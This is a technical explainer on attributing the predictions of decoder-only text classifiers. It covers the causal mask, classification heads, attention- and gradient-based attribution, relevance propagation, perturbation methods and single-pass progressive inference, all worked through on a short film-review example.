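# Explaining the predictions of decoder-only text classifiers from their intermediate predictions

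## How a decoder-only model classifies a text, and what it means to explain the result

Text classification sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or politics or sport for news stories. Many classifiers today are decoder-only language models, such as GPT and Llama, adapted to output a class instead of the next word. Such a model can predict a class after every piece of the text. The predictions before the final one are its intermediate predictions, and the way they change along the text gives some information about which words drove the final class. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024) built explanation methods on this observation in *Progressive Inference*.

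### Tokens, layers and the causal mask

Take the review "Dull start. Wonderful ending." A language model receives it as a series of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of text fragments. Common words usually have a token of their own, rarer ones come out in pieces, and spaces count: in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" at the very start of a text and "Hello" after a space have different token numbers. Suppose that the tokenizer, the program that does the cutting, splits the review into seven tokens: "Dull", "start", a full stop, "Wonder", "ful", "ending" and another full stop. (The real cut differs from model to model.)

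The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and then revises all the vectors in a series of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden vector. In each layer, an attention step first adds information to each vector from the vectors at other positions, and a feedforward step then updates each vector separately (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

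Attention is the only place where tokens interact, so a lot hangs on which positions it can reach. Write $x_j$ for the vector that position $j$ has on entering the layer. Leaving aside that a layer runs several such sums in parallel, attention in a decoder-only model adds to position $i$ the quantity

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W,$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix and the weights $a_{i,j}$, which the model computes from the vectors themselves, are positive and sum to one. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. It blocks every position from using later tokens. Encoder models have no such condition, and their sum runs over the whole text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, designed the best-known encoder so that each position draws on both its left and its right context in all layers.

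Because the mask applies in every layer, the hidden vector at a position never depends on later tokens. Before the first layer, the vector at position 3 depends only on token 3. The first layer mixes in positions 1 and 2, which depend only on tokens 1 and 2, and each later layer mixes the same three positions again. Running the model on "Dull start." alone therefore gives the same three top-layer vectors as running it on the full review, up to rounding. This would not hold in BERT, where the vector for "Dull" also depends on the later word "Wonderful".

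### The classification head

A classifier must turn all these vectors into one answer, and encoders and decoders usually do so using vectors from opposite ends of the text. BERT's tokenizer puts a special marker before the first word. Like every position in an encoder, the marker's position can use the whole text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a final linear layer, the classification head, takes the marker's last-layer vector and returns class probabilities. In a decoder, a marker at the front could use only itself, so the head takes the last token's vector, the only one that can draw on the full review. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) follow this split when they test both kinds of model in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, and *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) attaches a head to the last token of Llama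 3.

The convention of reading the last token has reasonable support. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that this clearly beat other ways of pooling the vectors in Google's Gemma models, as long as the causal mask stayed on. But on two sets of patent texts, *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) reported almost the same scores from averaging over all positions.

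In the notation of Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, the head computes

$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_t + b).$$

Here $h_t$ is the $D$-dimensional last-layer hidden vector at position $t$. For $K$ classes, $A$ is a $K \times D$ matrix and $b$ is a vector of $K$ numbers, both learned in training. The expression $A h_t + b$ gives one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

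Ordinary classification evaluates this formula at the last position, $t = T$, but the formula works at any $t$. A single forward pass (one run of the model over the text) already produces $h_1$ to $h_T$, and applying the head to all seven vectors takes almost no extra compute. The output at $t = 3$ is the intermediate prediction for "Dull start." Because of the causal mask, the classifier would have given exactly this output if the review had ended there.

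That equality holds only if the classifier reads the last token of the text itself. Yousefiramandi and Cooney instead append an end-of-text token and read its vector, so in a classifier like theirs the vector at position 3 is not the one the head would receive for the review "Dull start." More generally, the head usually learns only from the last tokens of complete texts, so it has not been trained to give sensible outputs for incomplete ones.

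A decoder-only model reads each token using only the text before it, which is a handicap in classification when models are otherwise matched. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared paired encoders and decoders and found that the encoders classified much better. Okada and colleagues saw the same at half a billion parameters on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the encoder scored 80.2% and a matched decoder 73.0%. But a decoder of the same size already trained on about ten trillion tokens reached 84.9%, and heavily trained decoders are the models most people have available. Removing the causal mask, which hides later text from each position, during fine-tuning also helps, according to *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models*, which reports higher average scores for Gemma 2 without it. A classifier modified this way no longer has intermediate predictions in the sense used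 here, since every position can use the whole text.

A decoder-only model can also classify a text without an added head, because its output layer already gives every token in its vocabulary a logit as a candidate for the next token. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) describes putting the text in a prompt that lists the classes and asks for one of them, running the model once, and applying softmax to the logits of the label words alone. This works for classes that the model never trained on, although the answer can change with the order in which the prompt lists them. The two approaches can be similarly accurate. On a five-class patent task, Yousefiramandi and Cooney's best model with an added head (Llama-3.2-3B) had an F1 score of 0.860, and the best model that they fine-tuned to write out the label (Mistral-7B) had 0.853, a difference that was not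 statistically significant. F1 balances missed labels against false ones.

The choice matters more for explanation. An added head gives class scores at every position. But if the question comes after the text, a prompted model uses the vector at "start" to predict the next token of the review, and a label word is expected only at the end of the prompt.

### Positions and layers

"Intermediate" has two easily confused meanings in this field. Hugging Face's implementation of GPT-2 can return the hidden vector for every position at every layer, and the grid below shows these positions and layers for the seven-token review. F marks the final prediction, P an intermediate prediction and L an intermediate-layer prediction.

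| | Dull | start | . | Wonder | ful | ending | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 (last) | P | P | P | P | P | P | **F** |
| Layer 11 | L | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| Layers 2 to 10 | L | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| Layer 1 | L | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| Token vectors | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Moving left from F removes text, and moving down from F removes layers of processing. The P under the first full stop uses every layer but only the review up to that point, while the L at layer 11 in the last column uses the whole review but only the layers up to that one. An L is harder to interpret than a P because the head was trained on last-layer vectors, and vectors from lower layers may encode the same information differently. One must either assume that the existing head still works at the lower layer or train another for it.

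### Input attribution

An input attribution gives each part of the input, called a feature, a number for how much it raised or lowered a given output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes the common case as one score per input position, and calls the scores signed if they distinguish tokens that raised the prediction from those that lowered it. For the "positive" logit of the example review, signed scores might be −1.5 for "Dull" and +2.5 for "Wonderful" (invented numbers). Unsigned scores would be 1.5 and 2.5, which show that both words mattered but not that they had opposite effects. Some methods can give only unsigned scores. Ferrando and colleagues describe one that uses the length of a gradient vector, which is never negative.

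A feature can be larger than a token. Few readers want separate scores for "Wonder" and "ful", and Kariyappa and colleagues allow tokens to be grouped into words or sentences. The review has seven token features, four word features if punctuation is left out, and two sentence features. Explanations with coarser features are shorter and need less computation, but they hide which word in a sentence influenced the prediction.

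The choice of output also affects how important a word seems. If the "negative" logit stays at 0, raising the "positive" logit from 4 to 6 increases the probability of "positive" only from 0.982 to 0.998. A word responsible for that rise looks important on the logit scale but negligible on the probability scale.

The most direct way to score a feature is to remove it and see what changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines input attribution this way, as the logit for the full input minus the logit with one token replaced by a stand-in for absence. When features interact, these scores may not add up to the total change in the output. Suppose a model outputs 1 with neither of two features, U and V, 3 with U alone, 2 with V alone and 6 with both. Removing U from the full input lowers the output by 4, and removing V lowers it by 3.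 Both scores include the effect of the interaction, so they sum to 7, although the output rises by only 5 from the empty input to the full one.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over the orders in which one could add the features:

| Order | Change when U arrives | Change when V arrives |
|---|---|---|
| U, then V | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| V, then U | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
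| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 |

The averages sum to 5, as they should. For $n$ features, with $N$ the set of all of them, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr].$$

A coalition $S$ is a set of features left visible while the others are absent, and $f(x_S)$ is the model's output on that reduced input. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two features, the fraction is one half for both coalitions, so the formula reproduces the values in the table.

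Exact Shapley values take too much computation for real texts. The seven tokens of the review form 128 coalitions, and 200 tokens form about $10^{60}$, so practical methods sample or take shortcuts. The shortcut that needs the least computation for a decoder is single-pass progressive inference, which credits each feature with the change in prediction when the model processes it. It therefore uses only one order, the order of the text. If U came first, it would get 2 and V would get 3, the reverse of the Shapley ranking.

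The formula also doesn't define what it means for a word to be absent. A common approach is to replace the word with a mask token or a vector of zeros. Madsen and colleagues object that a model not trained on such inputs is extrapolating, so its output may reflect the oddness of the input more than the role of the missing word. The causal mask helps here because it makes each prefix a coalition from which the later tokens are absent without being replaced.

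### Faithfulness and plausibility

Scoring every word in a text is easy, but knowing whether the scores are right is harder. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse when they call an explanation good. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader.

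A classifier might pick up a quirk of its training data and label any review ending in a full stop as positive. An attribution that highlights the word "Wonderful" would then be plausible but wrong. One that puts all the weight on the last full stop would look broken, but it would be faithful and would help somebody repair the classifier.

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often compare the highlighted words with words that people have marked, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes this as the common proxy. It can't stand in for faithfulness, however. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model's reasons would not need the explanation. Nor does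 an explanation's usefulness prove that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Sun compared three forms of highlighting and found that, for explanations made of linked pairs of text spans, closer agreement with human marking traded off against one standard measure of faithfulness.

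Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model, because explanations simplify and so lose something. They call for measures of how faithful a method is on a given task or kind of input. Madsen and colleagues divide faithfulness into two testable conditions. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, what happens when the input is actually changed (agreement), and the changed inputs must be of a kind that the model's training covered (validity).

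Either condition can fail. For example, exact Shapley values can fail agreement, since U has a Shapley value of 3 but removing it from the full input lowers the output by 4. They would pass a test that averaged over orders, so whether an explanation counts as faithful depends on which changes one tests. Validity is also uncertain for intermediate predictions. "Dull start." is normal English, unlike a review full of mask tokens, but a head that learned only from complete reviews has had little training on one that breaks off after "Wonder".

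## Attribution methods built for encoders, applied to causal decoders

Several families of attribution methods compute their scores from a network's attention weights or from its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the input changes. Researchers developed the transformer versions of these methods mostly on encoders such as BERT. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes them as well suited to encoders and harder to apply to decoder-only models.

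Some of the objections to using these methods on decoders concern text generation, not classification. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, object that an explanation of a class label does not show why a model picked one word out of its whole vocabulary. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, add that noise can build up when a model generates text over many steps. A decoder with an added classification head predicts a class label in one step, so neither objection applies to it. Feng and colleagues also object that the methods approximate a very non-linear network with linear pieces, but encoders are non-linear too. The remaining difficulty is the causal mask, which affects some of these methods much more than others.

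### Last-layer attention

The method that needs the least computation reads off how strongly the final position attends to each token in the last layer. It averages these weights over the layer's heads, which are the attention sums that run in parallel:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(L,h)}_{T,j}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads and $T$ is the last position. The causal mask removes nothing from row $T$. For BERT, one would use the row of the `[CLS]` token at the start of the input instead.

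An attention weight refers to a position, but by the last layer the vector at that position no longer represents one word, because earlier layers have mixed other words into it. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) measured the consequences in a six-layer model that had no causal mask and was trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. Last-layer attention had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of blanking out each token.

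Encoders also have this problem, but in a decoder information mixes only from earlier words into later positions. A later word can therefore receive credit that belongs to an earlier one, but not the reverse.

Attention sinks push the scores in the opposite direction. A sink is a position that receives heavy attention whatever its token means, and in decoders it is usually the first token. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is useful to it, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stresses that softmax never gives an allowed position a weight of exactly zero, and cites experiments in which the sinks weakened when softmax was replaced with a function that can assign zero. *StableMask* (2024) attributes the effect to the uncertainty of predicting from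 an unfinished text. To reduce it, the method puts pseudo-attention scores in the masked positions, where they take up some of the weight.

A token can have a large attention weight but little influence. Attention multiplies each token's transformed vector by its weight and adds the result, so a weight of 0.8 on a very short vector contributes little. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show that "Dull" and "Wonder" push the prediction in opposite directions. The lack of negative weights is as much a problem in BERT as in GPT-2.

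How much a sink harms an explanation depends partly on the tokenizer. Llama's tokenizer puts a begin-of-text marker at the front, which one can leave out of the explanation. GPT-2's adds no marker by default, so the sink in the example review would be "Dull", a word that does matter to the class. A reader couldn't tell from the weight alone whether it came from the word's position or its relevance to the class.

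Raw attention can still be useful. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports earlier findings that attention-based scores for identifying which parts of a given context shaped a generated answer were accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. The paper's own method learns how much to weight each head's attention. This is consistent with the idea that some heads carry information relevant to the output while others mostly attend to the sink, and that a plain average mixes the two.

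### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to deal with the mixing. Instead of reading only the last layer, it traces the weights back through all layers to the original tokens. Write $a^{(l)}$ for the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads. Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, and rollout represents this by giving half of the weight to the identity matrix $I$:

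$$R = \tilde a^{(L)}\,\tilde a^{(L-1)}\cdots\tilde a^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde a^{(l)} = \tfrac12\, a^{(l)} + \tfrac12\, I.$$

Entry $R_{T,j}$ is then the score of token $j$. In the verb model, rollout raised the correlation with blanking out from 0.29 to 0.71. The gain was much smaller for DistilBERT, a compact encoder, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. There Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients, and the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

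All of these models could use the whole text at every position. A small calculation shows what happens under a causal mask. Take three tokens and suppose that every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can reach. Adding the residual half gives, in every layer,

$$\tilde a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row of $R$ holds the scores. It changes quickly with the number of layers:

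| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 4 | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| 12 | 94% | 5% | 1% |

Without the mask, each token would end up with about a third of the weight after 12 layers. The tokens in the example differ only in their order, so the 94% comes from the mask alone. If we trace backwards from the last position, each layer moves some weight from the third token to the first two, and some from the second to the first. Weight that reaches the first token stays there, because the first position can attend only to itself.

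Wu and colleagues proved that weight also drifts to the first token when attention is not uniform. They studied a network of causal attention layers with one head each, no residual connections and bounded weight matrices. In their theorem, the share of every token after the first shrinks exponentially with depth, whatever the text. These shares come from the product of the attention matrices, which is rollout without the residual half. Putting the residual half back slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because every row after the first still passes some weight to earlier tokens. Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens also only slows it. In their experiments, position encodings that favour nearby tokens partly offset the drift.

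Rollout's skew toward early tokens may partly reflect a real bias in the model, which is how Wu and colleagues read the theorem. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) used a gradient-based measure on four causal models and found that the importance of each position kept much the same profile across texts, even when the words were scrambled. But those profiles were skewed toward both the beginning and the end of the text, while rollout in a deep decoder is skewed toward the beginning. Rollout also leaves out the feedforward steps and the vectors that the attention weights multiply, so its skew can be large even in a model whose output barely depends on the first token.

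Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder both rollout and their second method, attention flow, would be biased towards the initial tokens, and advised first normalising for how many tokens each position can reach. Running plain rollout on GPT-2 therefore goes against their advice. But normalising can also amplify errors. In the 12-layer example, dividing the scores by the shares that uniform attention gives would multiply the third token's score, and any error in it, by about 130.

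Attention flow treats attention weights as capacities in a network and computes the maximum flow from each token to the output. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to decoders and adds a correction for positional bias, which should give all tokens equal scores when all capacities are equal. The paper describes the bias as favouring later tokens, because they have more incoming connections. For a fixed output position, however, the input tokens differ in their outgoing connections, and early tokens have more. With three tokens, several layers and equal capacities, the maximum flows from the first, second and third tokens to the last position are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, as Abnar and Zuidema's warning would suggest. The method is also slow, with a running time that grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

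### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring the predicted class into the calculation. Their method, GAE for short, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score $f$ with respect to that weight. It sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and accumulates the result from the bottom layer to the top:

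$$\bar a^{(l)} = \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a^{(l,h)}} \odot a^{(l,h)}\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar a^{(l)} R.$$

Here $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix. The gradient should help with attention sinks. If changing the attention weight on the first token hardly changes the class score, the product of the gradient and the weight is small even when the weight is large.

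The size of the gradients determines how much of rollout's skew remains. In the three-token example, if every gradient were 1, the update would multiply $R$ by $I + a$ in each layer. That is twice the rollout matrix, so the scores would again be 94, 5 and 1%. If every gradient were 0.1, the shares would be about 48, 29 and 23%, excluding the 1 that each token starts with. These shares are still skewed towards early tokens, but a real difference between words could easily outweigh the skew.

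GAE also needs two adjustments on a decoder. Chefer and colleagues read the row for BERT's marker, but on a decoder one must read the last token's row. The second adjustment concerns the starting value of 1, which falls on the token whose row is read. In BERT that token is the marker, which is not a word, but in the example review it is the final full stop, which could then look important.

Discarding the negative products does more harm. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout because it can't distinguish contributions for a class from contributions against it, which makes relevance accumulate where it should cancel. Their own method is class-specific, but it still can't give "Dull" a negative score for "positive", only a score of zero or above. Running the method again for "negative" shows what supports that class, in both encoders and decoders.

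### Input times gradient and integrated gradients

Gradient methods can leave attention weights aside altogether. The simplest takes the length of the gradient with respect to a token's input vector $x_j$, which again has no sign. Multiplying the input by the gradient restores it:

$$\phi_j = x_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

The gradient adds up the effects of a small change along every route through the network, and the causal mask determines how many routes each token has. Counting only the attention steps of a 12-layer decoder, 78 routes lead from the first of three tokens to the last position, 12 from the second and one from the third. Without the mask, each token would have 177,147 routes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) makes the related point that the first token influences every later hidden vector, while the last position, which produces the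 output, is most affected by the compression of many tokens into one vector. If early tokens have larger gradients because of these features of the model, the gradients reflect the model correctly.

The serious defects of input times gradient come from two transformer components that encoders also contain. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) found that these components break conservation, the requirement that the scores sum to the output.

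One problem is normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Suppose that a word's vector is $(3, 4)$, that normalisation divides it by its length, 5, and that the output is the first entry of the result, 0.6. The gradient is $(0.128, -0.096)$. Multiplying by the input gives 0.384 and −0.384, so the word's total score is 0, even though the output depends only on that word. This happens because input times gradient measures the effect of stretching the vector, and stretching doesn't change the normalised result. GPT-2 and Llama normalise the last vector again just before the head, so in these models the scores nearly cancel at the first step back from the output.

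The other component is the attention head, where a word affects the output both through its own vector and by changing the attention weights. Input times gradient adds these two effects, and Ali and colleagues showed that the sum differs from the output by a term that depends on how the vectors vary with the scores used to compute the weights. As a result, some heads get too much credit and others too little.

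Gradients are also noisy. They describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and *RelP* (2025), a method for tracing which internal components produce an output, notes that they become less reliable in large networks. Integrated gradients reduces the noise by averaging over a path. It starts from a neutral baseline $b$, often a vector of zeros, and moves to the real input in $m$ steps:

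$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{\,b+\frac{k}{m}(x-b)}.$$

With enough steps, the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. All words move from the baseline to the input together, so the formula has no built-in bias towards either end of the text. But each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Kariyappa and colleagues use as many steps as there are features, so a 200-word review takes about 400 passes.

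An accurate sum can take many steps. In the example above, the vectors $(3,4)$ and $(1.5,2)$ give the same normalised result, so on the path from zero the whole change in output happens right at the start. A ten-step sum misses it and gives scores of about 1.12 and −1.12, which add to 0 instead of 0.6. Real networks are less extreme, and one can catch the error by checking the total. But a correct total doesn't guarantee that the scores are informative. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Bilodeau and others (2024) that covers integrated gradients and doesn't involve causal masks. The theorem shows that methods whose scores add up correctly and combine linearly across models can do no better than guessing at predicting how a model would react to local changes in its input.

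### Relevance propagation and its revisions for decoders

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it down the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to what each input contributed. If an input $x_i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, its relevance is

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, r_j.$$

A neuron that receives 3 from one input and −1 from another has the value 2. If its relevance is also 2, the inputs get 3 and −1, so the signs survive. (In practice one adds a small number to the denominator, since it may be close to zero.)

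Attention and normalisation are not linear, so the rule doesn't cover them. Ali and colleagues solved this by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants while computing the explanation. In the example of the vector $(3,4)$, holding the length fixed at 5 assigns 0.6 to the first entry and 0 to the second, which add up to the correct total. Input times gradient gives the same result if those quantities are frozen, which takes a few lines of code.

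Freezing the attention weights ignores how the model computed them. If "ending" matters only because it makes the last position attend to "Wonder", it gets no credit for that. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore propagates relevance through the weights too. Where the model multiplies two quantities, such as an attention weight and a vector, each gets half of the relevance. The weight's half then passes back through softmax to the vectors that determined the weight. Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on decoders, including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B, and reported more faithful scores than those from existing methods.

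Because of the equal split, the relevances assigned to three or more multiplied numbers can depend on the order in which a program multiplies them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A program that first multiplies 2 by 3 assigns relevances of 6, 6 and 12 to the three numbers. A program that first multiplies 3 by 4 assigns 12, 6 and 6, even though it computes the same function and setting any of the three numbers to zero would remove the full 24 in both programs.

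You and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on two sets of film reviews and compared both versions of LRP with the effect of removing each token. The older version with frozen weights agreed better with the removal effects, mostly because of the middle and later layers. AttnLRP has the better record on tests that delete or insert tokens in order of importance, so which version is more faithful depends on the test. Causal masking can't explain the disagreement, since BERT is an encoder.

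*Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier LRP rules leave out the position encodings, which mark each token's position, and so lose part of the relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for basic operations such as addition and multiplication instead of whole modules, so that a new architecture doesn't need new rules. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) still takes its transformer rules from AttnLRP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that under some rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance, which conservation does not prevent.

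Arora and colleagues train a mask to rank components by how much the output depends on them, instead of writing rules by hand. On a benchmark with four decoders, the largest of them Llama 3.1 8B, the learned masks beat integrated gradients, AttnLRP and every other baseline in the comparison. However, the benchmark evaluates methods on internal components such as attention heads, and a method that finds the right heads may not be the best at ranking the words of a review.

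### How much of the difficulty comes from the mask

If the causal mask caused gradient methods to fail, they should do worse on every decoder than on an encoder. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used the same task to compare an encoder, BERT, with two decoders, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. Each model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and each attribution method had to explain the difference between the two logits. The table gives the share of sentences in which the verb's subject was among the two tokens the method scored highest.

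| | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
| Length of gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Input × gradient | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| LRP with frozen weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |

Random scores do worse on BERT because its inputs are longer. The length of the gradient works well on BERT, passably on GPT-2 and hardly better than chance on Llama. Input times gradient is at chance on GPT-2 and somewhat above it on Llama. GPT-2 and Llama have the same causal mask, so the mask can't explain why the two differ so much. Arras and colleagues could not find the cause, and they note that most components of the models are similar. Results on their larger models were much the same, with AttnLRP at 0.885 on Llama-3.2-3B.

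The experiment assumes that a model which picks the right verb form did so because of the subject, which is likely but not certain. The results also depend heavily on labelling the subject correctly. For one method on GPT-2, Arras and colleagues obtained 0.81 on a related measure where an earlier paper had reported about 0.60, and they attribute the gap to wrong labels in the earlier benchmark. The three families differ in training data and tokenizer as well as in the mask, so a cleaner test would use encoders and decoders trained in the same way, like the pairs in *Seq vs Seq*.

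Attributions can favour certain positions even in models without a causal mask, so such a preference doesn't prove that the mask is the cause. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applied six attribution methods to two classifiers based on BERT, which has no causal mask, and found preferences for certain words and positions in both the older and the newer model.

"Transfers poorly" is therefore well established for unnormalised rollout and attention flow, where it follows from the arithmetic and where the inventors said so themselves. Last-layer attention has a known weakness in sinks, but its accuracy varies a lot between models. For gradients and relevance propagation it is a matter of degree. They can fail badly on a particular decoder, yet their known defects also exist in encoders, and revised rules can work very well on a recent decoder. (The newest models in Arras and colleagues'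 comparison date from 2024.)

### Changing the input instead

Perturbation methods avoid these questions by treating the network as a black box. Leave-one-out removes each word in turn, Kernel SHAP removes many combinations of words, and both give signed scores. You et al. use leave-one-out as their reference because it always gives the same scores to two programs that compute the same function.

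Madsen and colleagues' objection to unfamiliar inputs applies here too, and Huang and Chan describe some ways to avoid the problem. ReAGent uses a separate encoder to generate natural replacements for the missing words, which adds computation. Value Zeroing sets token representations inside the model to zero without changing the text, but it requires many forward passes.

The causal architecture still has a small effect. Deleting "Dull" from the example review makes "start" the first token, which may then become the attention sink. The output may therefore change both because a word is missing and because the model distributes its attention differently. A fixed marker at the front of the input should reduce this effect.

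The causal mask also reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out, which takes 200 runs besides the original on a 200-word review. In a decoder, removing a word doesn't change the vectors before it, so one can store those and recompute only the later ones, which roughly halves the computation on average. Removing the last token requires no recomputation, because the output without it is the intermediate prediction one position earlier.

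## Attributing a class to the change each word makes when it is read

A decoder's output at the second-to-last position is already its output for the text without the last word. Single-pass progressive inference (SP-PI) takes the prediction at each word as if the text ended there, and scores the word by how much that prediction differs from the prediction at the previous word. Kariyappa and colleagues at JPMorgan presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024.

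To use SP-PI, one runs the classifier once on the whole text, applies the classification head at the last token of each feature, and takes the differences:

$$\phi_i = p_i^c - p_{i-1}^c.$$

Here $p_i^c$ is the logit (not the probability) of the explained class $c$ at the end of feature $i$. With invented logits for "positive", the example review comes out like this:

| Feature | Logit at its last token | Attribution |
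|---|---|---|
| (no text yet) | 0 | |
| Dull | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| start. | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| Wonderful | 0.7 | +2.5 |
| ending. | 1.2 | +0.5 |

Each full stop counts as part of the word before it, since leaving it out would lose any change that happens there. The head classifies the text only at the ends of words, so it never classifies a text that breaks off after "Wonder", one token before the end of "Wonderful". If the features are sentences instead, their scores are −1.8 and +3.0, the sums of their words' scores. Shapley values don't generally add up this way, because merging words changes which coalitions exist.

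Applying the head at every position takes very little extra computation. In the smallest GPT-2 with two classes, the head needs 2 × 768 = 1,536 multiplications per position, while the 12 layers below it need about 85 million. Standard software may not return these extra predictions. The GPT-2 classifier in vLLM, a program for running language models, applies the head only to the last token, so users have to apply it to the other positions themselves.

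Explaining a single logit has a drawback because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the "positive" and "negative" logits both rise by 1 at some word, SP-PI gives that word +1 for "positive" even though the probabilities stay the same. Explaining the "positive" logit minus the "negative" one would remove this shared change.

### The sum of the scores and where it starts

The attributions always add up to the total change in the logit. When one adds them, every logit between the two ends appears once with a plus, in its own feature's score, and once with a minus, in the next feature's score. Only the ends remain:

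$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n = p_n^c - p_0^c.$$

In the example, the scores sum to 1.2 − 0. Shapley values have the same property, which Kariyappa and colleagues call local accuracy. For SP-PI it is a weak guarantee, because the intermediate predictions cancel in the sum, and the total would be correct even if they were all replaced with random numbers.

The proof also uses $p_0^c$, the logit before the model has read anything, which Kariyappa and colleagues don't define. A decoder has no position before the first token, so one has to choose a value.

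The simplest choice for the value before the first word is zero. Feng and colleagues use it in TDD-forward, a 2024 method that applies the same subtraction to next-word predictions, so the first token's score is its whole prediction. They track the probability of one candidate word minus that of another, so zero means no preference between the two. A class logit of zero does not have this meaning. If the head favours "positive" because most of its training reviews were positive, the first word's score in every review includes that bias.

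Another option is to apply the head at a begin-of-text marker, if the tokenizer adds one. The output there is the same for every text, which suits a baseline, but the head was not trained to classify from the marker alone. The baseline can also be the model's average output over the data, which reflects how common each class is, as in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019).

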